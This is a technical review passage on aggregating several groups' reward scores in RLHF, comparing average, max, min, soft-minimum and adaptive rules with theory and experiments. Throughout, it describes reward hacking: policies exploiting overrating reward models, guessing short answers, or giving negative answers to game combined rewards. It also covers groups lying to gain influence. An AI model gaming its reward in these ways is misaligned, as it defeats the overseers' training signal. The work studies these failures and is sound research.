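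Li and colleagues used their model to calculate how small the auxiliary weight has to be when no response can earn both rewards. At ρ = 0.9, anything below the primary weight is safe. At ρ = 0.5, the auxiliary weight must stay below 52 per cent of the primary weight if the policy starts out mostly primary-favouring, and below 29 per cent if it starts out mostly auxiliary-favouring. At ρ = 0.3, the limit for the primary-favouring start drops to 21 per cent, and for the auxiliary-favouring start even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much. A training set contains problems of many difficulties, so a weight that is safe for some may be too large for others.

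The exception was the 4B model with negative answers, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This was close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and the model gave negative answers only 4.1 per cent of the time. The same weights failed on the same model with brevity and on the smaller model with negative answers, so success in one run is weak evidence that a weight will work in another. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, doubling the weight on accuracy relative to format and length raised final accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent, still below the untrained model's 55.9.

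Rewards with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and the set of rollouts is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two groups' scores have equal weights but standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.95 and 0.32.

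Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. To correct this, they standardise each reward within the set of rollouts before adding the rewards together, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence.

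Standardising did not help in the experiments by Li and colleagues, as the table shows. Yuan and colleagues had better results with *GDPO*, which also normalises each reward separately. With equal weights, it left accuracy at 52.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 under ordinary GRPO. The two studies' rewards may explain why their results differ, because far more correct answers fit within a 2,800-token limit than within a 200-token limit. In the theoretical model, too, separate normalisation can preserve the primary-favouring behaviour if enough responses earn both rewards.

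When the scores come from different groups, standardising them also involves a value judgement. It removes differences in spread that come only from how each group's reward model was trained, but it also discards real information about a group whose scores vary widely because its members care strongly. Standardising could also magnify noise when a group's scores for a set of rollouts are almost equal.

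### From qualities to groups

All these experiments treat correctness as the main goal, and Li and colleagues list the need for a single primary reward as a limitation. With several groups, there may be no such reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a gate that gives auxiliary rewards only for correct answers. Applying that gate to several groups would mean counting the other groups' approval only when one particular group approves.

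The theoretical model can still be applied to groups. Let the primary reward be the approval of a group that is hard to please and the auxiliary reward the approval of one that is easy to please. If the target gives them weights w_P and w_A, the primary-favouring behaviour beats the auxiliary-favouring one by

(1 − η)(ρ · w_P − w_A)

Averaging leads to the auxiliary-favouring behaviour, which counts as hacking if and only if ρ · w_P exceeds w_A. When the groups count equally, ρ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so neglecting the hard-to-please group is the best policy by the stated target, however unfair it looks. If ρ is 0.5, neglect becomes hacking once that group counts for more than twice as much as the other. A target might give it that weight because it has more members or its members have more at stake.

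The same reasoning applies to the maths results. Training the 4B model on the average of the correctness and brevity rewards gave an accuracy of 0.207, and every response was short. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.503, and 19.9 per cent of responses were short. The second policy is better only if correctness is weighted more than about 2.7 times as heavily as brevity.

The conclusion again changes under an egalitarian target, by which averaging produces a hacked policy. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, averaging ends with the hard-to-please group satisfied 10 per cent of the time. A policy that used the auxiliary-favouring behaviour for 47 per cent of its responses and the primary-favouring behaviour for the rest would satisfy each group about 53 per cent of the time.

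Even with equal weights, errors in the reward models can change whether the policy counts as hacked. A group may look easy to please only because its reward model approves responses the group doesn't like. Suppose the easy-to-please group likes only a fraction c of the responses that its reward model alone approves, while every other approval is accurate. The policy is then hacked when ρ · w_P > c · w_A, which reduces to ρ > c when the weights are equal.

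In the federated survey task, a group can score low even when its reward is no harder to earn than the others'. Suppose 80 per cent of people in three countries would answer yes to a question, and 20 per cent in two others. If each country's score is 1 minus the gap between its share and the policy's estimate, as in one of the formulas in *APPA*, an estimate of 80 per cent has an average score of 0.76. An estimate of 56 per cent, the average share across the five countries, scores only 0.71. Training on the average score therefore favours an estimate that exactly matches the three majority countries, and the other two have no influence over it. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result.

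Averaging may also do less damage with groups than with correctness and brevity. People in different groups often like the same things about an answer, and Yuan and colleagues found little crowding out when rewards moved together. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on equally weighted scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which came from a learned reward model and were highly correlated. All three scores rose by at least 17 points, and adaptive weights added only 0.6 points to their mean. But the same reward model also produced the test scores, so the experiment could not show whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

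The training algorithm may also matter. Srewa and colleagues' federated system uses PPO, which does not standardise rewards across rollouts for the same prompt. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with PPO and equal weights, accuracy ended at 54.3 per cent, close to the untrained model's 55.9. Format compliance reached only 53.5 per cent, compared with 94.4 under GRPO, so PPO may simply have optimised the combined reward less. Li and colleagues' proof also covers exact policy-gradient training, which has no standardisation, so switching away from GRPO does not remove the underlying incentive.

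## Taking the highest score: one mistaken or exaggerating group is enough

When the server takes the highest score for each response, only one group's score counts. If that group's reward model overrates the response by 0.3, the combined reward can be too high by the full 0.3, however low the other groups' scores are. If the server averaged the scores of ten groups instead, the same mistake would add only 0.03.

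The policy can also exploit a different reward model on each prompt. Suppose there are 20 models, and each has a large overestimate that the policy can reach on 5 per cent of prompts, independently of the others. At least one model is then exploitable on 64 per cent of prompts, although a check of any single model would find the problem on only 5 per cent. If the models share their errors, as copies of one network may, the share of exploitable prompts falls from 64 towards 5 per cent. The danger comes from large, rare overestimates. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, where all the errors were of ordinary size, the max was less vulnerable than a single model.

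Even when every group's score is accurate, taking the highest one does little to reward compromise. In the earlier survey example, 80 per cent of people in three countries would answer yes, and 20 per cent in two others. Under the max, estimates of 80 and 20 per cent both earn a perfect 1, while the five-country average of 56 per cent earns 0.76. The policy could copy one country on trade and another on religion, choosing whichever it already predicts best. Srewa and colleagues warn that the max may neglect underrepresented groups.

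### How the leading group takes over

The α family shows how this happens by degrees. A group's influence, exp(α·r_i) / Σ exp(α·r_j), is the derivative of the combined reward with respect to that group's score, and the influences act as weights that add up to one. PPO compares the combined rewards of different rollouts without differentiating the reward models. When each group gives two rollouts similar scores, the difference between their combined rewards is roughly the weighted sum of the differences in the groups' scores. The weights therefore determine how much each group's scores affect which rollout training favours.

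The table uses scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its last column shows how the combined reward changes if a rewording raises group 1's score by 0.02 and lowers each of the others by 0.05.

| α | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | Weight of group 3 | Change in combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.027 |
| 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | −0.019 |
| 5 | 79% | 18% | 4% | +0.007 |
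| 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | +0.017 |
| ∞ (max) | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.020 |

At α = 5 training already favours the new wording, although the other two groups together lose five times what group 1 gains. Other non-linear rules can behave similarly, such as the weighted p-norm in *Projection Optimization*, a paper on RLHF with several objectives and groups. With positive scores and equal weights, a group's influence under the p-norm is proportional to r_i^(p−1), so influence concentrates on the highest-scoring group as p grows.

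For positive α, a lead tends to reinforce itself. Group 1's weight is exp(α·(r₁ − r₂)) times group 2's. At α = 5, the change of wording raises this ratio from 4.5 to 6.4, so group 2's score counts even less in the next change. Under the max, group 2 already has zero weight, so its score can fall to zero without affecting the combined reward, as long as group 1's score stays highest.

Sampling adds to the effect, because the policy learns from its own responses. Li and colleagues point out that this compounds the lead of whichever behaviour is ahead. In their model, the expected push towards a behaviour is its average advantage multiplied by how often the policy already uses it. Suppose 45 per cent of responses please only group 1, 5 per cent please only group 2 and the rest please neither. The max gives the first two kinds of response the same reward, yet the push towards the first is nine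 times as strong. Averaging would have the same bias between these two kinds but, unlike the max, would give a higher reward to a response that pleased both groups.

The max also meets the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem on easy and hard rewards, because it treats the two rewards alike and gives 0 for no success and 1 for one or two successes. The theoretical policy therefore ends up serving the group that is easier to please. At ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the behaviour favouring that group has an expected combined reward of 1, against 0.91 for the alternative. This is a prediction, since Li and colleagues did not include the max among the rules they compared in training.

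### When one satisfied group is enough

The max makes sense when the goal is to please at least one group. For instance, someone might ask for a film to watch with whichever group of friends likes the suggestion. A film that one group loves and the others would skip is then better than one that every group finds tolerable. The max also suits groups of specialists who recognise good work only in their own field, so a low score shows only that the work is outside that field.

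In such cases, training is supposed to favour one group, so favouring it is not reward hacking. But the policy can still exploit a reward model that overrates its group's approval. It may also please the same group on every prompt, because the max does not require it to favour different groups on different prompts. And many prompts differ from the film example because the answer affects everyone. With advice on a public policy, for instance, one group's approval does not make up for harm to the rest.

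### What a false score buys

So far we have assumed that the groups report their scores honestly. But the server in the federated system cannot check the scores, so a group that wants more influence can send false ones.

How much a group gains by exaggerating depends on the rule used to combine the scores. The next table reuses the invented answers A, which scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 from the three groups, and B, which scored 0.55 from every group. Scores must lie between 0 and 1. For each rule, one group that dislikes the honest result tries to change it.

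| Rule | Honest winner | Unhappy group | Raises its favourite to 1 | Lowers the rival to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A, 0.60 to 0.55 | Group 3 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.60 | B wins, 0.55 to 0.50 |
| Max | A, 0.90 to 0.55 | Group 3 | B wins, 1.00 to 0.90 | No effect, A stays at 0.90 |
| Min | B, 0.55 to 0.30 | Group 1 | No effect, A stays at 0.30 | A wins, 0.30 to 0 |

A group can shift the combined score by exaggerating its praise under the max, its dislike under the min, or either one under the average. Adding groups does not weaken this effect under the max, where one group among a hundred can still raise any response's score to 1, or under the min, where one group can still lower it to 0. If every group learns to exaggerate under the max, each gives its favourite response a 1, so all the favourites tie and the scores no longer show how much any group likes them.

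Under the average, one group in twenty can move a response's combined reward by at most 0.05. That can still change which response scores higher if the groups' honest preferences are mild. Suppose nineteen groups each prefer A to B by 0.05, a total of 0.95. If the twentieth group slightly prefers B but reports 0 for A and 1 for B, its difference of 1 exceeds that total, and B gets the higher average.

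Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a rater benefits from lying when rewards are averaged. One rater cares only about thoroughness and the other only about warmth. The first answer offers half a unit of each quality, and the second offers three quarters of a unit of thoroughness and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, the first answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the thoroughness rater also claims to dislike warmth, the first answer's reported total drops to 0.5 and the second wins. The lying rater's real approval of the winning answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie works under the max–min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues, in a version of the example where the second rater gives both qualities half weight.

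A single dishonest rater can do far more damage than that. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a rater claims to like a feature as strongly as possible, although nobody values it, including the rater. The policy then switches from an answer that everyone else likes to one that is nearly worthless to everybody, and the rater gains only a tiny amount. This is a worst case rather than a forecast because, as in the example of the twenty groups, the honest raters' preferences are weak enough for one extreme report to outweigh them together.

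Incentives to lie also arise outside such constructions. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proves a theorem about training that maximises the groups' total reported welfare, without payments. If a group's scores are all positive and take at least two different values, some false report leaves it strictly better off, whatever the other groups report. The theorem assumes that the trained model can still produce every possible response, and it covers only lies about preferences, not about group size.

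### Charging groups for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Park and colleagues, gives an example of one rater gaining by lying when the combined score is based on the minimum. Each rater reports a probability for each of two answers, and the rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. One rater favours the first answer by 0.6 to 0.4, and all the others favour the second by 0.8 to 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets one third. If the lone rater instead reports 13/15 for the first answer and 2/15 for the second, the combined result becomes exactly 0.6 to 0.4, which is that rater's true preference.

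Their remedy is a charge based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, under which each participant pays for the harm its report does to the others. Let P_j be group j's reported opinion and d(P_j, p) its distance from a combined opinion p. The server chooses the p* that minimises the total distance over all groups, and charges group i

c_i = Σ d(P_j, p*) − min over p of Σ d(P_j, p)

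where both sums leave out group i. The charge is therefore how much closer the other groups could have come to what they reported if group i had not taken part.

A group cannot reduce its total loss by lying. That loss is the group's own distance from p* plus the charge. Apart from the last term of the charge, which the group cannot influence, this equals the sum of every group's distance from p*, with the group's own distance measured from its true opinion. The server minimises exactly this sum if the group reports truthfully.

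The same principle applies to answers A and B under the average. Group 3 could make B win by giving it a 1, which would raise the group's real approval of the winning answer from 0.30 to 0.55, a gain of 0.25. But the other two groups together score A at 1.50 and B at 1.10, so group 3 would pay 0.40 and end up worse off. Honest groups sometimes pay too. When everyone tells the truth, A wins only because of group 1. Groups 2 and 3 together score B at 1.10 and A at 0.90, so group 1 pays 0.20.

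The guarantee holds only if each group values money and the outcome on a common scale, so that a charge of 0.25 exactly cancels a gain of 0.25, and if the groups' real dissatisfaction follows the distance d. Park and colleagues show that their family of rules fits this scheme, but each α comes with its own distance. An organisation that picks α because it seems fair is therefore also assuming that the groups' dissatisfaction follows the distance for that α. If that assumption is wrong, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

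Somebody must also have the power to collect the money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters or an AI company could adjust their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. Park and colleagues tested reward models and compared summaries in their experiments, but they did not test the charges. Even a perfect charge would only make a group report what its reward model predicts. If the reward model overrates a response by mistake, the policy can still exploit the error, and the group may be charged for it.

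### Resisting lies without payments

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k raters will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, even with unlimited data. For twenty raters, that is at most 5 per cent.

The proof treats preference learning as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With at least three possible winners, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must follow one fixed voter. A randomised strategyproof rule can only choose at random among such dictatorships and rules confined to a fixed pair of options. If every rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice that they like almost as much, the shared choice would satisfy everyone. A strategyproof rule will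 instead mostly pick one rater's favourite, which the other raters value hardly at all.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Their method estimates every rater's weights, takes the median of each weight across raters, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If most raters want less of a feature, a rater who wants more cannot make the median positive by claiming to want it a hundred times as much.

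With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It also depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover the behaviour of every policy that training might produce, including those that would result only from a lie. Ordinary performance guarantees require the comparisons to cover only the best policy.

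The result also assumes that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is doubtful for language, since an answer can hardly become more detailed without becoming longer. In a federated system, the groups would have to agree on the features and send the server information about their weights, because the server cannot compute this median from the scores alone.

The protection also reduces welfare for honest groups. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the bound on lost welfare is √(d/k) + k·√(d/n). More comparisons per group (n) shrink only the second term, and increasing the number of groups (k) from 5 to 20 requires sixteen times as many comparisons per group to keep that term constant. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the proof assumes that the two converge as groups are added. They may not if opinion is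 skewed. If 60 per cent of groups give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40 per cent give it −1, the average is −0.34 but the median stays at +0.1 however many groups take part, so the policy keeps adding a feature that 40 per cent of groups strongly dislike.

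## Taking the lowest score: protection and its limits

Taking the lowest score protects against errors that taking the highest score would reward. If one group's reward model wrongly gives a response a score of 1 and another group's model gives it 0.2, the combined reward is at most 0.2. The policy can get more than 0.2 only by writing a response that the second model scores higher.

This protection has a definite limit. Let v_i be group i's real approval of a response, e_i the error in its score, and k the group whose real approval is lowest. The lowest score cannot exceed group k's score, so

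min over i of (v_i + e_i) ≤ v_k + e_k

When the combined reward is the lowest of the groups' scores, it can overstate the lowest real approval by no more than the error in the reward model for the group that approves least. Suppose three groups' real approval of a response is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. If only the second group's model overrates the response by 0.4, the lowest score is still 0.3. If only the first group's model overrates it by 0.4, that group's score becomes 0.7, and the lowest score rises to 0.6 because the other two groups' scores are still 0.6.

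Taking the lowest score does not protect against scores that are too low, since one reward model's mistake is enough to lower the minimum. These mistakes don't increase the policy's reward, but they steer training away from good responses.

The min also rewards compromise. In the earlier survey example, with three countries at 80 per cent yes and two at 20, an estimate of 80 per cent gives the best average score but scores only 0.4 for the two minority countries. The min is highest at an estimate of 50 per cent, which scores 0.7 for every country.

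### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a proof that one reward model cannot represent groups that disagree. Let φ* be the parameters of a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices, and φ_u those of a model that fits group u. They show that

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the population and D is the upper limit on the length of the response's feature vector. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. For example, if 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer the first of two answers, ε is 0.7. When one group makes up 90 per cent of the population and the other 10 per cent, the guaranteed mismatch is nine times as large for the smaller group.

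They then bound the alignment gap, the reward a group loses because the policy was not trained for that group alone. This bound also grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. They call it an impossibility result, but even with separate reward models, when two groups' ideal policies differ, any single policy falls short for at least one of them. Their method determines how the shortfall is shared.

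The algorithm needs no labels saying who belongs to which group. The developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In tests with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

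The policy is then trained on the objective

maximise over π:  min over u of E[r_u] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, then makes a PPO update using the reward model of the group with the lowest average. The reward model changes when a different group has the lowest average.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max–min objective produced positive and concise ones.

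Their larger experiment used Tulu 2 and three pairs of simulated groups. For each group in a pair, the table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the original.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

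Max–min training beat the 10:1 models by 8 to 12 points for the worst-off group, with no visible loss for the other group. But its two reward models were trained on equal numbers of raters, so the 1:1 models are the fairer comparison. Compared with those, max–min training improved the worst-off group's results by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 test prompts, chance can move a single result by about 7 points.

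The experiment also included no run that averaged the two separate reward models, so some of the benefit may come from having separate models rather than from taking the minimum. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, so a policy that exploited GPT-4's biases would have looked successful.

### Two objectives called "min"

The two meanings of "min", the lowest group average in MaxMin-RLHF and the lowest score for each rollout in the federated system, can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In this example, two groups score each policy's answers to two prompts:

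| Policy | Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Lowest group average | Average of lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Policy A is better if judged by the lowest group average, and policy B is better if judged by the average of the lowest scores. The choice between these measures depends on whether a good answer to one prompt makes up for a bad answer to another. It plausibly does for film recommendations over a year, but not for medical advice, where one bad answer can do lasting harm.

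The average of the lowest scores cannot exceed the lowest group average, so if the average of the lowest scores is 0.6, every group averages at least 0.6. A low value is harder to interpret, because policy A scores 0 on this measure without neglecting either group overall.

It is easy to switch from one objective to the other without noticing. *Projection Optimization* starts by combining the scores for each response, but its algorithm combines expected rewards, and the paper connects this second form to MaxMin-RLHF.

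The two objectives also protect differently against reward hacking. Suppose three groups have average rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the third group's reward model mistakenly gives a response 1 while the others give it 0.1. The per-rollout minimum is 0.1, so the response still gets a low reward. MaxMin-RLHF instead uses the score of 1 in the PPO update, because the third group has the lowest average. The other groups' low scores matter only later, if their averages fall below the third group's.

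A result by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, a method for combining separately trained policies, explains why this can happen. They show that

max over π of min over u of (E[r_u] − β · KL) = min over λ of max over π of (E[Σ λ_u · r_u] − β · KL)

where the weights λ_u are non-negative and add up to one. The policy that solves the max–min problem therefore also maximises a weighted average, with the weights set to the worst case. Within that average, a false high score from one group can still offset low scores from others. The per-rollout minimum does not allow this.

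### The least accurate model can take control

A small group is likely to have both an inaccurate reward model and a low score, and when its score is the lowest, max–min training optimises the policy for that inaccurate model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment while varying the proportion of data from the group that wanted short reviews. As this group shrank, max–min training served it worse, and the resulting policy fell well short of one trained on the group's true reward. The group had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its scores came near the majority's.

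Reward models tend to be less accurate for groups with less data. For linear reward models, the bound on the error in a group's parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from that group, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a bound about ten times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn a set of features from everyone's data and use each group's own data only to weight those features. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue. But the shared features could give every group's reward model the same errors, as PluralLLM's shared network could.

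Taking the lowest score can give extra weight even to a reward that is pure noise. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with between 5 and 17 yes-or-no criteria for each answer. For one criterion, they flipped the judge's verdict half the time, so that it carried no information. Taking the minimum gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight. With twelve criteria, that would be about 17 per cent instead of 8. Part of the extra weight may have arisen because they chose a criterion on which the model was already weak.

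In the survey example, a single mistake can change the answer for everyone. If the predictor for one of the two minority countries puts its share at 0 instead of 20 per cent, the estimate that maximises the lowest score moves from 50 to 40 per cent, and the real score in the three majority countries falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The estimate that maximises the average stays at 80 per cent. A group that deliberately reports low scores can exploit the same weakness.

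An accurate but harsh reward model can also determine the combined reward on its own. If one group's model never gives a score above 0.2, the combined reward never exceeds 0.2, and the policy can let every other group's score fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without penalty.

### Lowest on whose scale?

The lowest score means little if the reward models have different zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty when training the reward models.

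Wang and colleagues instead subtract a baseline from every score:

r(x, y) − β · log E_ref[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

The expectation is taken over the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. Group 1 scores them 0 and 1, while group 2 scores them 5 and 4. Group 1's score is always lower, so the minimum favours the second answer and ignores group 2's preference. After the correction, the scores are −0.62 and 0.38 for group 1, and 0.38 and −0.62 for group 2. Both answers now have a minimum of −0.62, because the groups' preferences are opposite and equally strong.

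The correction makes the scores overlap but does not equalise their spread. If group 1's original scores were 0 and 2, they would become −1.43 and 0.57. The second answer would win again, because group 1's score for the first answer would be the lowest.

The baseline also changes which group the min protects. Each group's score is its approval relative to the reference model, so the lowest score goes to the group that has gained least, even if the reference model already served that group well. A group that the reference model served badly gets no extra protection for its worse start, and someone has to decide whether that is fair.

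### What the other scores could have told the policy

Each rollout's combined reward is its lowest score. A response that scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 from three groups therefore earns the same reward as one that scores 0.3 from all three. Training does not push the policy towards the first response, although it is better for two groups and worse for none.

A soft minimum keeps some of this information. Montero and colleagues standardise each score across the rollouts for a prompt, then combine the scores using the α family from earlier with a negative α. They gradually lower α from −0.5 to −2, which moves the rule from near the average towards the minimum. In the noise experiment, this method gave the useless criterion only 1.2 times an equal share of the weight.

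They compared the rules by training Qwen2.5 models for 300 steps and testing them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring criteria. The table shows the mean of five runs, first at each run's best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

| Model size | Average | Min | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.178 → 0.111 | 0.180 → 0.136 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| 7B | 0.192 → 0.022 | 0.190 → 0.041 | 0.214 → 0.152 |
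| 14B | 0.207 → 0.042 | 0.243 → 0.157 | 0.254 → 0.217 |

Continued training lowered the test score under every rule, which shows over-optimisation. The minimum lost less than the average at 3B and 14B, but at 7B it lost almost four fifths of its best score. The soft minimum kept the largest share of its best score at every model size. However, the researchers chose its α values from 7B results on the same medical task, which favours it somewhat. The rewards also measured different criteria for a single answer rather than the preferences of different groups.

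### When partial success earns nothing

Taking the lowest score avoids the takeover that Li and colleagues proved for the average. Their theorem assumes that a response that succeeds on one reward scores higher than a response that succeeds on neither. With yes-or-no rewards, the min gives both responses 0. In their model, the primary-favouring and auxiliary-favouring behaviours then each earn the combined reward with probability η, so neither has an advantage. By the argument that Li and colleagues use for other ties, the policy should settle on whichever behaviour it used more at the start. If no response can satisfy both rewards, the policy learns nothing.

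Taking the lowest score still did badly in training. The table shows pass@4 in the maths experiments, which rewarded correctness together with either brevity or negative answers.

| Model and second reward | Untrained | Correctness only | Average | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 |
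| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative answers | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answers | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 | 0.235 |

When brevity was one of the rewards, both Qwen models ended up guessing in about nine tokens. The untrained 4B model gave a correct, short response only 0.3 per cent of the time, so at most about 2 per cent of sets of eight rollouts would have contained one. A long, correct solution earned nothing, so the reward did little to encourage reasoning. Guessing raised the rate of correct, short responses to 20.5 per cent.

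Li and colleagues' method produced more responses that were both correct and short than the min did, even though the min rewards only those responses. The method gives half a point for a correct answer, a full point for a correct and short one, and nothing for brevity alone. The 4B model trained this way gave correct, short responses 33.2 per cent of the time. The half point kept it solving problems while it learned to shorten its solutions. The min failed here because training got stuck and did not reach an available policy with a higher combined reward.

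The failure with negative answers was different. On the roughly 95 per cent of problems whose correct answer was not negative, every response earned 0, so the reward did not discourage the policy from giving negative answers. A policy could earn the highest possible combined reward by solving every problem whose correct answer was negative and getting all the others wrong. The 4B model gave negative answers to 76 per cent of the problems whose correct answer was not negative, and its accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent. The 1.7B model did not learn this shortcut and improved at mathematics in general, though less than when trained on correctness alone.

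Taking the lowest score clearly helped in one case. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a 128-token brevity reward, averaging the rewards led the model to give answers without reasoning, and fewer than 30 per cent were correct. When they used the lowest reward instead, the model reasoned within the limit and its accuracy stayed above 55 per cent.

Group scores that vary continuously should cause fewer of these problems, because raising the lowest score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the reward. The risk is greatest when each group can only approve or disapprove and few responses satisfy every group.

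### Why the min is safer with several models of one group

Researchers originally used the min on ensembles, in which all the reward models predict the same group's preferences. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from a model that predicts a range of possible rewards r:

−β · log E[exp(−r / β)]

This is the α family again, with α = −1/β, so a small β gives a result close to the minimum. A more negative α means greater distrust of the reward models in an ensemble, but greater priority for the worst-off group when the rewards come from separate groups, so a value chosen for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

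The protection is also much stronger in an ensemble than across groups, because an ensemble's minimum is too high only if every member overrates the response. If each of five members independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, this happens once in 100,000 responses. Now suppose there are five groups, each with its own model, and one group dislikes the response while the other four like it. The minimum is then too high whenever the first group's model overrates the response, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

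Real ensembles do worse than this because their members share errors. When every model scores a response too high, the lowest score is also too high, whether the models represent one group or many.

Each group could take the minimum over its own ensemble before reporting a score to the server. If the server then took the minimum of those scores, it would often treat the group with the least data as the worst off, because the members of an ensemble tend to disagree more when the group has little data. For example, if the errors of five members have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one group and 0.05 in another, the first group's reported score will be about 0.17 lower on average, even when both groups like the response equally.

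## Weights that adapt during training

Averaging the groups' scores can neglect the same group for a whole run, and taking the lowest score can leave one group in control. Adaptive rules are meant to avoid both problems by raising a group's weight during training while its scores are low and reducing it as they rise. Srewa and colleagues designed one such rule, APPA, for federated training. It uses only the scores that the groups already send to the server.

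### How APPA works

The server keeps a history h for each group, which starts at 0. In every round it goes through four steps:

1. It converts the histories into weights that add up to one:

   α_g = exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_j) / 0.1)

2. It combines the N groups' scores for each rollout:

   combined reward = log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g) )

   If the groups' scores are already nearly equal, with a fairness index of 0.99 or more, it takes the plain average instead.

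3. It uses the combined rewards for a PPO update.

4. It updates each history with the group's average score for the round, r̄_g:

   new h_g = 0.8 · h_g + 0.2 · r̄_g

The weights are a softmax over 1 minus each group's history, so the group with the lowest history gets the most weight. The softmax has a temperature of 0.1, and lowering it would concentrate the weight further. At 0.1, a group whose history is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times as much weight. Two groups with histories of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore get weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

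The history is a moving average in which an old score's influence halves about every three rounds, so the weights respond gradually. If two groups scored 0.8 and 0.6 in every round, the lower-scoring group's weight would be 0.50 in round 1, 0.60 in round 2, 0.73 in round 4 and 0.86 in round 11.

### Close to a weighted average

The combination formula looks like the α family, but each group has its own α and there is no division by α at the end. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

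combined reward ≈ (1/N) · Σ α_g · r_g + ½ · Var(α_g · r_g)

where Var is the variance across groups. The first term is the weighted average of the scores, divided by N. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, everything after that term adds at most a²/8, where a is the largest weight. With weights of 0.12 and 0.88 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the first term is 0.274 and the exact reward is 0.288.

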